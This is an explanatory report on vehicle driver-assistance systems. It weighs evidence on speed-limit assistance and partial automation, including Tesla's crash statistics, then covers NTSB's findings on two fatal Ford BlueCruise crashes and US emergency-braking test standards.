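The European Commission review divides speed-limit assistance into three types. It rated the benefit of systems that only warn the driver as unclear. Systems that help the driver slow down, for example by making the accelerator pedal harder to press or by reducing engine power, were rated positive. Those that prevent the car from exceeding the limit were rated strongly positive, on a par with AEB combined with forward collision warning.

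Stricter systems are more effective because they depend less on the driver's cooperation, but their mistakes do more harm. If the software misreads a 120 km/h limit as 50 km/h, a warning is merely irritating, but a system that cuts engine power could leave the car moving dangerously slowly in fast traffic until the driver overrides it.

The EESC (2026), an EU advisory committee, says the systems required on electric vans notify drivers when they exceed the speed limit. A notification can help a driver who missed a sign, but it does much less to stop one who speeds on purpose. According to the European Commission, fewer than half of drivers in many EU countries keep to the limit on city roads. It is unlikely that most of the others missed a sign.

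A small reduction in speed can prevent a serious injury. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 32 meters ahead of a car, and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 9 m/s². From 50 km/h, the car stops just in time. From 60 km/h, it is still traveling at about 45 km/h when it hits the pedestrian.

Researchers have tried to predict how many crashes these systems will prevent across the EU in 2030. A thesis, *Safety impact of advanced driver assistance systems in Europe*, combined three estimates for each system: how many cars will have it, what share of injury crashes it targets, and how many of those crashes it prevents. In simplified form:

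Reduction in all injury crashes = share of cars equipped × share of crashes targeted × effectiveness

The thesis predicts that AEB will reduce crashes by 5.6%. Speed-limit assistance that only advises the driver comes second, ahead of lane keeping assistance and reversing cameras.

Speed-limit assistance probably ranks so high, despite its unclear benefit, because speeding contributes to so many crashes. The Commission estimates that excessive or inappropriate speed is involved in 10% to 15% of all crashes and about 30% of fatal ones. If half of all cars had speed-limit assistance and it prevented one in five of their speed-related crashes, total crashes would fall by 1% to 1.5% and fatal crashes by about 3%. The one in five is an assumption, and the true figure depends on how many drivers slow down when the car warns them.

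That figure is hard to get from crash records, because speed influences almost every type of crash and quasi-induced exposure therefore lacks a good baseline. Even the number of times a car is struck from behind may change if it slows to the limit and the traffic behind it does not. Connected cars could provide better evidence, because researchers could compare the speeds of the same drivers on the same roads with the warnings on and off.

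## Whether partial automation prevents crashes

Partial automation keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead. Independent studies have found little evidence that it prevents crashes beyond those that the emergency systems in the same cars already prevent. Tesla reports much larger benefits, but drivers choose when to turn its systems on, which makes a fair comparison difficult.

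### Why it might help

In simulators and road tests, drivers using adaptive cruise control left longer gaps, tailgated less and changed lanes less often, according to research Cicchino reviewed. At 100 km/h, following two seconds behind another car instead of one gives a driver an extra 28 meters to react. Cadillacs also braked hard less often with Super Cruise on than when drivers drove manually or used only adaptive cruise control in similar conditions. Lane centering could also keep a car from starting to drift out of its lane.

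Partial automation adds to the benefit of the emergency systems only if it prevents crashes that they miss, such as those at very high closing speeds. It may miss many of the same dangers, because it relies on similar sensors. Any gain also has to outweigh the harm from drivers paying less attention while it is on.

Partial automation could prevent only a small share of crashes in any case. Cicchino notes that only 6% of police-reported crashes in the United States in 2021 were rear-end crashes or unintended lane departures on interstate highways, the roads where drivers use these systems most. If drivers used partial automation for half of their interstate miles and it prevented half of these crashes, total crashes would fall by 1.5%. AEB and lane keeping assistance already prevent some of those crashes.

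### What insurance claims show

HLDI, the insurers' data institute, studied claims for 2017–19 Nissan Rogues and 2013–17 BMWs and Minis. Rogues with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property than Rogues without them, according to IIHS. Adding adaptive cruise control or ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation system, brought no further reduction.

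On the BMWs and Minis, forward collision warning and AEB were associated with 13% fewer of these claims, and with 25% fewer on cars that also had adaptive cruise control. But Cicchino found that the cars with adaptive cruise control also had better AEB, which used a camera as well as radar and worked at all speeds. On some models without adaptive cruise control, AEB worked only up to 35 mph. The better AEB could explain the larger reduction. BMW's partial automation system, Driving Assistant Plus, added no significant benefit.

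Because claims data do not separate highways from parking lots and city streets, they could easily hide a modest benefit on highways.

### Nissan Rogues on fast and slow roads

Cicchino looked for such a hidden benefit in police reports from 17 states, covering the same models from 2013 to 2022. She counted rear-end crashes and unintended lane departures on limited-access highways, and estimated each group's mileage from odometer readings. The rear-end crash rates at first appeared to favor ProPILOT Assist. Rogues with AEB alone had 49% fewer rear-end crashes per mile than Rogues without it, and those that also had ProPILOT had 62% fewer.

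She then repeated the comparison on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less. Drivers seldom use partial automation there, and below 37 mph ProPILOT's lane centering works only when the car is following another vehicle. If ProPILOT were preventing the crashes, the difference should have largely disappeared.

| Crashes of Rogues with ProPILOT | Reduction compared with emergency systems alone | 95% confidence interval |
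|---|---|---|
| Rear-end, highways | 26% | 0% to 45% |
| Rear-end, slow roads | 43% | 20% to 59% |
| Lane departure, highways | 25% | 0% to 44% |
| Lane departure, highways in the dark | 43% | 6% to 65% |
| Lane departure, slow roads | 31% | 7% to 49% |

The reductions were at least as large on slow roads, so something other than ProPILOT probably explains much of the difference. One possible explanation is that Rogues with ProPILOT were more likely to have better headlights. IIHS rated the Rogue's headlights poor unless the buyer chose a premium package. Before statistical adjustment, Rogues with ProPILOT had 41% fewer lane departures per mile in the dark than those with only lane warning and lane keeping, but only 12% fewer in daylight.

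Headlights are unlikely to be the whole explanation. In other IIHS research, cars with headlights rated acceptable had about 15% fewer single-vehicle crashes at night than cars with headlights rated poor, far short of 43%. Headlights should also matter less for rear-end crashes, since the car ahead has its own lights. The people who paid extra for ProPILOT may have driven more carefully.

The slow-road comparison has its own weakness, because Cicchino knew only each group's total mileage, not its mileage by road type. Suppose ProPILOT owners drove 40% of their miles on highways and other owners 30%. If the system had no effect and both groups drove equally carefully, ProPILOT owners would still have 33% more highway crashes per total mile and 14% fewer crashes elsewhere. The comparison could therefore understate a real benefit on highways and show a benefit on slow roads that didn't exist.

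The BMW results were weaker. Cars with Driving Assistant Plus had 11% fewer lane departures on highways than cars with only lane warning and lane keeping, but the confidence interval runs from a 17% increase to a 32% reduction. Cicchino did not compare rear-end crashes, because the cars with partial automation also had better automatic emergency braking.

### Old cars and unknown use

These studies cannot rule out a modest benefit. Cicchino knew which cars had partial automation but not whether it was on when they crashed. In a field test of Volvo's system, drivers used it for an average of 8% to 20% of their highway miles, depending on the version, and individual drivers ranged from 0.2% to 65%. At 20% use, even a system that halves the relevant crashes when it is on would reduce them by 10% overall. Cicchino's study had 73 highway rear-end crashes of Rogues with ProPILOT, too few to detect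 a reduction of that size reliably.

The cars are also old, and current systems may be better. Both of the systems she studied required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, and neither used satellite positioning to limit its use to suitable roads. In the newer PARTS data, lane centering showed no clear benefit beyond that of lane keeping assistance, but those data do not record whether drivers used the systems either.

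### Studies that know when the system was on

Researchers at the University of Michigan used data sent by Cadillacs to compare the cars' crashes with Super Cruise on and off. They found only eight relevant crashes, far too few for a useful estimate.

Lennox, Scully and colleagues, who work for the engineering consultancy Exponent, reviewed this study and others in *Assessing the Impact of Driver Assistance Technology* (2024) and reached a more favorable conclusion than IIHS. They found that every statistically significant difference in crash rates favored partial automation. They found no sign of the overall increase in crashes that laboratory studies of distraction might lead one to expect.

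The first point is less persuasive. They count HLDI's BMW study among the favorable studies, but it showed no significant benefit from adding partial automation to the other systems. Comparing a car that has the whole package with one that has none gives partial automation credit for the effect of automatic emergency braking. Their own new analysis found fewer highway crashes with Tesla's Autopilot on, but it used figures that Tesla publishes.

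### How highway miles create a false benefit

For years, Tesla published the average number of miles between crashes with Autopilot on and off. The company's figures for the third quarter of 2025 were 6.36 million miles per crash with Autopilot and 993,000 without it, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment*. These figures compare different kinds of driving, because people use Autopilot mainly on highways, where crashes are rarer.

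An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a system has no effect on safety, and cars crash 20 times per 100 million miles on highways and 40 times on other roads. Drivers travel a billion miles with the system on, 93% of them on highways, and a billion with it off, 30% on highways.

| | System on | System off |
|---|---|---|
| Highway crashes | 186 | 60 |
| Crashes on other roads | 28 | 280 |
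| Total crashes | 214 | 340 |
| Miles per crash | 4.7 million | 2.9 million |

On each type of road, the crash rate is the same with the system on or off, but the system appears to cut crashes by 37% when all road types are combined.

In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, Goodall (2023) took the 93% and 30% from a study of Teslas driven mostly around Boston and used them to adjust Tesla's figures from 2018 to early 2021. He took the difference in risk between roads from a large study of ordinary drivers, who crashed about twice as often per mile off the freeway as on it. Before the adjustment, Teslas had 43% fewer crashes per mile with Autopilot than with only their emergency systems. Afterward, they had 10% fewer on average, and in two of the 11 quarters the rate with Autopilot was higher.

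Even the 10% is uncertain, because Goodall had to treat every road with a limit of 55 mph or more as a freeway and had no data on weather or traffic. His adjustment may have been too small. In Tesla's more recent data, from 2025, manually driven Teslas had about 3.5 times as many serious collisions per mile off the highway as on it. With that ratio, the useless system in the example would appear to cut crashes by 57%.

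### Tesla's changed baseline

Tesla has also changed the figures it compares Autopilot with. It used to report manual driving in two groups, with and without active safety features such as AEB. In January 2023 it merged them and revised its past figures, saying it had found duplicate records and events in which no airbag or similar restraint had deployed.

Goodall (2024), in *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates*, found it hard to explain Tesla's merged crash rate for manual driving with and without active safety features. Teslas turn AEB on at the start of every drive, so most manual miles should have counted as driving with those features. But the merged rate was close to the old rate for driving without them. In eight of 11 quarters it was higher than both old rates, which is impossible for an average of the two unless the underlying data also changed.

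The revision made Autopilot look much safer. For the first quarter of 2021, the original figures gave 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot and 48.8 with active safety features alone, so the Autopilot rate was 51% lower. The revised figures were 21.6 with Autopilot and 101.6 without it, which made the Autopilot rate 79% lower. Goodall suggests that Tesla may have classified crashes in an unusual way or left out some data, but he could not tell which. Lennox and colleagues took their figures from Tesla's website in May 2023, after the revision, so their result probably depends on the revised figures.

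### Tesla's case for Full Self-Driving

Tesla now has better evidence for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system that also works on city streets. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of data supporting its application for European approval, gives the number of miles and collisions for each of four types of road. The collision data cover "major" collisions, in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed, in North America from January to October 2025.

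| Type of road | System on, per million miles | Manual with active safety, per million miles | Reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.118 | 0.213 | 45% (34% to 54%) |
| Arterial | 0.144 | 0.459 | 69% (55% to 78%) |
| Urban collector | 0.383 | 0.760 | 50% (41% to 57%) |
| Local access | 0.597 | 0.999 | 40% (21% to 55%) |

Across all roads, Teslas had 61% fewer major collisions per mile with the system on. If drivers had used it on the same mix of roads as they drove manually, the reduction would have been about 48%. The choice of road therefore explains less than half of the difference.

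Tesla has other good arguments. It points out that both groups consist of its own cars, which record collisions in the same way. It counts collisions regardless of who was to blame, and includes those in which the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. It also says it spent several months auditing the data with RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority.

Results from Europe are similar. Between April 10 and July 26, 2026, Teslas in five countries had no highway collisions in 26.0 million miles with the system on, compared with 88 in 266.8 million miles of manual driving, according to EVWire (2026). At the manual rate, they would have had about nine collisions with the system on, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But no third party had verified the results, according to zecar.

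Drivers choose when to use the system, and a larger sample does not correct for that. Tesla acknowledges that it could not adjust for traffic, weather, time of day or difficult maneuvers, and that its results do not estimate cause and effect. If people turn the system off in heavy rain or before a confusing junction, the riskiest miles on each type of road count as manual driving. Owners who use the system may also be more careful than those who don't. The figures for the system cover only cars with one generation of Tesla's computer, while the manual group seems to include older cars.

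The five-second limit may exclude some relevant crashes too. If the car chooses the wrong lane and the driver takes control eight seconds before a collision, the crash counts as manual driving. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, an earlier critique of the company's statistics, Koopman (2025) adds that the most violent crashes can destroy the equipment that reports them, and that Tesla publishes no separate figures for deaths. He concludes that a fair comparison might show the system to be either safer or more dangerous.

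The newer data perhaps shouldn't be dismissed so readily, because only a large bias could explain away differences of 40% to 69%. But a bias that large is possible. In the PARTS study of lane keeping assistance, adjusting for differences between cars and drivers shrank a 32% reduction to 5%. Independent researchers would need Tesla's trip records to find out whether a similar adjustment would shrink the differences in the newer data.

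### The comparison with the average American driver

Tesla's best-known safety claim is much weaker evidence than its comparison between its own cars. According to Electrek, Tesla's website gives 5.3 million miles per major collision with Full Self-Driving and 660,000 for the average US driver, a factor of eight. But Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) reports company figures of about 2.2 million miles per major collision for manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Most of the gap is therefore between Teslas and other cars, and turning on Full Self-Driving accounts for a factor of about 2.4, before any adjustment for the type of road.

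The average American car is more than 12 years old, and many cars that old lack automatic emergency braking. Tesla also counts crashes differently for the US average, using a federal survey of crashes that left at least one car needing a tow, including some in which no airbag deployed. Koopman argues that this makes the average driver look worse. The federal data do not separate highways from other roads in a comparable way, so Tesla estimated that split from its own manually driven cars.

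Other carmakers publish flattering numbers. General Motors has claimed 700 million hands-free miles with Super Cruise and no crashes in which it was at fault. Koopman points out that this claim leaves out all other crashes, so nobody can compare it with an ordinary crash rate.

### What carmakers must report to the US government

Since 2021, NHTSA has required named manufacturers to report certain crashes under its Standing General Order. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets out the current rules. A company must report a crash on a public road if a Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the crash had one of these results:

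- someone died or went to a hospital for treatment
- a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other vulnerable road user
- an airbag deployed in any of the vehicles

A crash in which a vehicle is towed but none of these results occurs must be reported only if it involved an automated driving system (Level 3 or above). The reporting deadline runs from the day the company learns of an alleged crash from any source, such as a lawsuit or news story, even if it has not verified the facts.

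The current version of NHTSA's crash-reporting order took effect on June 16, 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report a serious crash, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). If several companies are responsible for the same vehicle, usually only one has to report. Companies no longer have to send routine updates when they have learned nothing new. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* says the changes reduce unnecessary burdens while keeping the safety benefits.

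The reports help NHTSA find possible defects, but they do not show which system is safest. Companies do not have to say how many cars they have sold or how far people drive them with the system on. When NHTSA published its first data in 2022, Tesla accounted for 273, or 69.6%, of the driver assistance crashes, according to Streetsblog California's *Fed AV Crash Report Underscores How Little We Know About Robocar Safety* (2022). Without the mileage, it is impossible to tell from that number whether Teslas crashed more often than other cars.

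Companies also differ in how many crashes they hear about. Some manufacturers' cars automatically send data after a crash, while other manufacturers may learn of one only if the owner contacts them. Suppose one company's customers drive a billion miles with its system on and have 100 reportable crashes, all of which it detects. A second company's customers drive 100 million miles with its system on and have 50 reportable crashes, but it learns of only 10. The first company reports ten times as many crashes, although its true crash rate is a fifth as high.

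NHTSA could make the reports far more useful if it also collected data on the miles driven with each system on, by type of road. But it would still have to account for crashes that some companies never hear about, and for drivers using the systems mainly when driving is easy.

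## Driver attention under partial automation

Partial automation leaves the driver to notice whatever the car misses. People are poor at this supervision and tend to get worse at it as the car's driving improves. In two fatal crashes in 2024, Fords in hands-free mode hit stopped cars at more than 70 mph. Neither the drivers nor the emergency braking responded, and the driver monitoring classified both drivers as attentive.

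### Why a reliable system is hard to supervise

A driver supervising lane centering can look away for ten seconds and usually nothing happens, whereas a driver who is steering has to watch the road to stay in the lane. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, cites decades of research showing that people struggle to stay alert when their task is to watch a machine work. Some drivers' minds wander without their noticing, while others decide to text or watch a video.

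People also miss dangers they don't expect. In laboratory experiments that the NTSB describes, volunteers watched very short clips of driving scenes. When half of the clips contained a hazard, they could usually detect it from less than half a second of video. When only 1% contained one, they missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time. Stopped cars in the lane are rare on a free-flowing highway, so a quick glance up from a screen gives little protection.

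Drivers' trust in a system grows with every uneventful trip. Suppose that, on average, a system fails and needs the driver to intervene once every 10,000 miles. After 1,000 miles, about 90% of drivers will never have seen it fail, and many may conclude that it doesn't. Yet 100,000 such drivers will have had about 10,000 failures between them. A distance of 1,000 miles is far too short for one driver to tell how often the system fails.

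Trust can also delay the reaction of a driver who is watching the road. The NTSB cites research in which drivers saw a hazard ahead but expected the car to deal with it.

Taking over also takes time, because the driver has to look up, recognize that the vehicle ahead has stopped, choose between braking and steering, and act. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, a hazard appeared about 2.5 seconds from a collision, just after the driver had looked back at the road. Drivers who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds responded in 1.5 seconds on average and had no collisions. Those who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took 2 seconds and crashed more often. At 75 mph, a car travels 17 meters in that extra half second. The drivers in the study were driving manually, and someone whose hands are off the wheel probably needs at least as long.

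### What drivers do with a month of practice

IIHS and MIT's AgeLab lent cars to volunteers for a month and recorded how they drove. One study followed 29 people using Pilot Assist, Volvo's partial automation system. In one group, drivers were distracted for more than 30% of the time the system was on.

Research that the NTSB reviewed found that drivers handle phones and other devices more, and look away from the road for longer at a time, when using partial automation than when driving manually. Reagan and colleagues compared two generations of one carmaker's system. Drivers using the newer one, which could steer for longer without interruption, did considerably more things unrelated to driving, so a technical improvement can make drivers worse at supervising the system.

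In the other month-long study, 14 people who had never used Autopilot drove Teslas with the system, which at the time checked for hands on the steering wheel. Drivers received a first warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at 65 mph. Over the month they learned to respond quickly enough to keep the warnings from escalating, but they did not become more attentive. Some of the warnings were probably unnecessary, since a driver can hold the wheel too lightly for the sensor to detect.

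These studies had 14 and 29 volunteers, too few to show how common distraction is among all owners. People may also behave better in a borrowed car fitted with cameras than in their own. The studies are more useful for showing how the same people change with practice.

In a 2022 IIHS survey of about 600 regular users of three systems, 53% of those using General Motors' Super Cruise (52% according to the NTSB) said they were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving, compared with 42% for Tesla's Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. With about 200 users of each system, the margin of error is roughly 7 percentage points. Chance cannot explain the low figure for ProPILOT, but the gap between Super Cruise and Autopilot is less certain.

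Users of all three systems said they were more likely to do things unrelated to driving when the system was on, and they believed this was safer than doing them while driving manually. Those most comfortable treating the car as self-driving reported the most of these activities. The survey cannot show whether the systems made people complacent or whether complacent people used them differently. The design of the system probably matters too, since Super Cruise, for example, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel.

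Distraction under partial automation has not clearly raised overall crash rates, perhaps because drivers look away mostly when the road seems safe, as some of the research the NTSB cites suggests. This habit limits the danger, but it protects drivers poorly when a car has stopped ahead on a quiet highway.

### Two Fords that hit stopped cars

BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system, allows hands-free driving on certain mapped highways while a camera on the steering column tracks the driver's eyes and head. Both Fords that crashed were 2022 Mustang Mach-E SUVs with the first version of BlueCruise. The table gives the main facts from the NTSB's investigation.

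| | San Antonio, Texas | Philadelphia, Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | February 24, 2024, 9:48 p.m. | March 3, 2024, 3:16 a.m. |
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph | 72.4 mph |
| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph, in a work zone |
| People who died | 1 | 2 |
| Time to see the stopped car, with nothing in the way | About 12 seconds | About 5 seconds |
| Last alert to look at the road | 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
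| Ford driver's blood alcohol | Police found no signs of intoxication | Estimated at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL |
| Monitoring system's classification in the last 5 seconds | Attentive | Attentive |

In both crashes, the driver was the only real safeguard. Above 65 mph, the Mach-E's adaptive cruise control does not slow down for a stationary vehicle unless its sensors have already detected that vehicle moving. Ford chose this design to avoid false braking for signs and bridges. The owner's manual warns that the system does not prevent crashes but does not specifically mention this limit.

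Automatic emergency braking (AEB) could still have activated at these speeds, but only if the radar and camera together gave the highest level of confidence that there was a hazard. Ford told the NTSB that it did not expect current systems to reach that level when approaching a stationary vehicle at highway speed in the dark.

### San Antonio

The Ford driver, a 44-year-old man, was following directions to a charging station on his way home to Houston. He had bought the car new, had driven it nearly 12,000 miles and understood how BlueCruise worked. A 1999 Honda CR-V had stopped ahead of him in the center lane of Interstate 10. The road was straight and lit, there was little traffic, and at least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. A driver ahead of the Ford had seen the Honda and changed lanes to avoid it.

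In the last five seconds before the crash, the Ford driver looked at the center screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After each glance he looked back at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Neither he nor the car braked. "I saw a black thing, and that's about all," he told police. The Honda's driver, who died, had a blood alcohol level of 0.326 g/dL, about four times the level at which Texas presumes intoxication. Alcohol may be why he had stopped, but the NTSB could not establish the reason.

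The monitoring system gave an alert only after the driver had looked away for five continuous seconds, and a brief glance at the road restarted the count. It therefore classified him as attentive, although he had spent four of the last five seconds looking at the screen. NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. Some of that time must have fallen just before that 30-second period, because one of the two alerts NTSB counts came 29 seconds before impact, when he had been looking away for at least five seconds.

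The last alert came early enough for the driver to prevent the crash. Eight seconds before impact, the Ford was about 270 meters from the Honda. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² can stop from the Ford's speed in about 130 meters. The alert probably made the Ford's driver look up, but he did not keep watching the road.

### Philadelphia

A Toyota Prius had apparently broken down in the left lane of Interstate 95, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra as its driver was getting out and the Prius driver was standing beside it. Both men died. The impact also pushed their cars into a passing Toyota Corolla, whose driver was unhurt.

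The Ford driver, a 23-year-old woman, had been drinking. About three and a half hours after the crash, a hospital measured 0.126 g/dL of alcohol in her blood serum, which the NTSB converted to 0.105 g/dL in whole blood. It then added the alcohol her body would have eliminated since the crash, at 0.01 to 0.025 g/dL per hour, and estimated that her level at the time of the crash was 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL. Pennsylvania law presumes impairment at 0.08 g/dL. A later test found THC, the main psychoactive substance in cannabis, but could not show whether it was still affecting her when the crash happened.

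For the last five seconds before impact, the monitoring system recorded that the driver was looking through the windshield and classified her as attentive with high confidence. A photograph from the same camera, taken two seconds before impact, shows her facing forward with her eyes open and holding an object that looks like a phone. When the NTSB tested a similar car, the system could not distinguish watching the road from looking at a phone in the same line of sight. Phone records show no call or text at that moment, and investigators could not examine the phone, so phone use is the likely but unproven explanation.

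Speed made the crash much harder to avoid. The curve and crest of the road allowed a clear view of at least 160 meters. A driver who takes 3 seconds to recognize the danger and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 90 meters to stop from 45 mph but 170 meters from 72 mph. The driver in this crash may have had even less time, because a Hyundai Genesis in front of her could have hidden the stopped cars until it swerved around them. The swerve was also a warning that an attentive driver might have noticed.

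The Ford's sensors registered the Elantra as a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact. The confidence level was 0, and automatic emergency braking (AEB) requires a level of 5. The car requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help.

BlueCruise kept the car in its lane at more than 70 mph through a work zone while the driver was paying little attention to the road. Without it, she would have had to steer through the curve herself, though a driver this drunk might well have crashed anyway.

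### Causes, recommendations and Ford's reply

NTSB found that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, likely by the navigation system. It attributed the distraction to overreliance on BlueCruise. The car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda contributed, as did the Honda's position in the lane. In the Philadelphia crash, the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond because of alcohol impairment, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction, likely by a phone. NTSB linked this distraction to both overreliance on the system and misuse of it.

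Overreliance is an inference in both cases, because investigators did not interview either Ford driver and people also look at screens and phones when driving manually. The inference is stronger in the San Antonio case, where the driver knew the system well and went back to the screen after two alerts.

Speeding also contributed to the Philadelphia crash, and the NTSB partly blamed Ford for the speeding. The Mach-E had speed-limit assistance that could adjust the cruising speed to the posted limit, but drivers could use BlueCruise without it. They could also set the assistance to allow 20 mph over the limit, which would still have allowed 65 mph in this work zone.

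NTSB made six new recommendations:

- Ford should improve driver monitoring in its new vehicles so that it adds up short glances away, distinguishes the road from a phone, and times its alerts to keep drivers' eyes on the road.
- Ford should make BlueCruise in new vehicles work only with AEB switched on, and should limit speeding according to what the system can handle and how complex the road is.
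- NHTSA should require monitoring with these abilities on all new cars capable of partial automation.
- NHTSA should require these cars to record how the system and its alerts were working before a crash.
- NHTSA should require them to notify the manufacturer automatically of crashes that it has to report.
- The Department of Transportation should issue guidelines on designing partial automation, including maximum speeds.

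It also repeated an earlier call for all new cars to detect drunk drivers. The Mach-E's monitoring camera could not have done so, because Ford designed it only to detect distraction.

Ford was slow to learn of the crashes, which explains the recommendation on notification. It learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from NTSB. NTSB suspects that Ford's limited knowledge of crashes helps explain why it reported only 35 driver assistance crashes to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2025, while Tesla, which learns of most crashes automatically from its cars, reported 2,439.

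Noble reports in *Safety board recommends changes to Ford BlueCruise after fatal crashes* that Ford's spokesperson said the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and called alcohol a key factor in "these incidents". Alcohol was clearly a key factor in Philadelphia, but in San Antonio the drunk driver was the one in the stopped Honda. The absence of equipment failures also means that a BlueCruise car working as Ford intended can drive into a stopped vehicle at full speed.

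Ford promised to seriously consider the recommendations. It also said that BlueCruise 1.4 and later versions work only with AEB switched on, but AEB was already on in both crashes. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, said the crashes would have happened even with the updated BlueCruise, according to Shepardson of Reuters.

In a letter dated April 14, NTSB (2026) asked Ford's chief executive to respond within 90 days. Unlike NTSB, NHTSA can force a carmaker to act, and it had three open investigations into BlueCruise when the report came out.

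Ford has since announced a more capable BlueCruise for 2027, which will drive from highway on-ramp to off-ramp under the driver's supervision (Levin, *Ford's Next-Generation Hands-Free System Aims To Take On Tesla FSD*). If drivers are less attentive when using more capable systems, the new version will need better driver monitoring than the one in the two crashes.

### Checking the hands and the eyes

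Steering-wheel sensors measure the small turning force of a driver's hands. They are a poor guide to attention, since a driver can hold the wheel while reading a message. Systems that rely on them can also allow long periods without any input. Before a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip and detected force on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The NTSB has since urged six carmakers to develop a better way to check that drivers are engaged. Keeping hands on the wheel should still shorten the time a driver needs to steer around a hazard.

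Gaze cameras are better at detecting distraction, but a person can look at the road without taking it in, as drunk or daydreaming drivers do. How well a camera works also depends on the rules in its software. Euro NCAP's criteria call for a warning after three seconds of looking away, or after a total of ten seconds within any 30. The count restarts only when the driver has looked ahead for two seconds. Under these rules the San Antonio driver might well have received another warning, unless he looked at the road for two seconds between his longer glances away.

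Stricter rules would also produce more alerts, but alerts do not necessarily make drivers supervise the car better. BlueCruise starts with a message or a chime, moves on to continuous sound and vibration, and finally slows the car to about 6 mph or stops it. This escalation is valuable when a driver has fallen asleep or collapsed and does not respond. In the 2024 crashes, however, both drivers apparently looked up when the car alerted them, so the alerts never got past the early stages. Like the Tesla volunteers, they responded to the alerts but supervised the car no better afterward. A system that became stricter after each alert, instead of restarting the sequence, might work better for such drivers.

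### Keeping the driver involved

Cooperative steering is meant to prevent boredom rather than detect its effects. It lets drivers make small steering corrections within the lane without switching the system off. In some designs the motor yields to a light touch, so the car holds its lane less precisely and drivers can feel that their input is needed. According to the NTSB, Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) found that sharing the steering in this way improved drivers' engagement.

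Cooperative steering is promising because it gives the driver something to do, but better engagement does not by itself show that it reduces crashes. It also works only while the driver's hands are on the wheel. BlueCruise allowed cooperative steering, but neither driver was using it just before the crash.

There is less evidence for driver training. A demonstration at the dealership can help someone who is new to a system, and people in rental cars may need it most. But the San Antonio driver already understood BlueCruise, and NTSB found that lack of familiarity was not a factor in its earlier partial automation investigations either. After thousands of uneventful miles, a general warning to pay attention probably has little effect. Specific facts might work better, because a driver who knows that the cruise control will not slow down for a stopped car when traveling above 65 mph has a concrete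 reason to keep watching.

Some drivers will be inattentive whatever the design, so better emergency braking may protect more people than any of these remedies. NTSB calculated that the Ford in the San Antonio crash would have hit the Honda at about 39 mph instead of 74 if it had begun braking hard 146 feet (45 meters) away, roughly the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. In a study of rear-end collisions that NTSB cites, the risk of serious or fatal injury was about 76% at the higher speed and less than 1% at the lower one.

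## How systems are tested, rated and required by law

A car can meet the voluntary American standard for automatic emergency braking (AEB) if it slows from 25 mph to 15 mph before hitting a parked vehicle. FMVSS 127, the federal standard due to follow, will require the car to stop from 50 mph without touching the vehicle. Consumer ratings fall between the two standards in some respects and go beyond both in others, for instance by testing whether a car brakes for motorcycles.

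### One track test, step by step

The simplest test in FMVSS 127 uses a soft dummy car standing in the middle of a lane. The dummy has the size, look and radar reflection of a real car, so the sensors treat it as one. The test car approaches at a steady speed of up to 80 km/h (50 mph), and nobody touches the brake. To pass, the test car must warn the driver with a sound and a light, then brake by itself without touching the dummy.

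At 80 km/h, a car that brakes at 9 m/s² needs 27 meters to stop, so it has to start braking at least 1.2 seconds before it would otherwise hit a test dummy. If it starts 0.2 seconds too late, it hits the dummy at 32 km/h.

In another version, a robot presses the brake pedal too gently, as many drivers do in an emergency, and AEB has to supply the missing force. The test speed rises to 100 km/h. If the robot's braking alone slowed the car at 4 m/s², the car would need 96 meters to stop from that speed, compared with 43 meters at full force.

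The dummy can also move. In one test, it travels at 80 km/h with the test car 12 to 40 meters behind at the same speed, and then the dummy brakes. If the dummy slows at 5 m/s², the test car must be braking fully within about 1.5 seconds when following at 12 meters, or about 2.8 seconds at 40 meters. Carmakers singled out this test as especially difficult.

In pedestrian AEB tests, adult and child dummies cross the road, stand in it or walk along it, according to *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview* by 4activeSystems, which makes test equipment. Some runs take place in the dark, with headlights on low or high beam.

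### Why carmakers object to a single run

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers in the United States, asked NHTSA to relax the pass mark for automatic emergency braking by allowing contact at up to 10 km/h and by passing cars that succeeded in, for example, five runs out of seven. NHTSA refused both requests in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), its reply to the carmakers' petitions.

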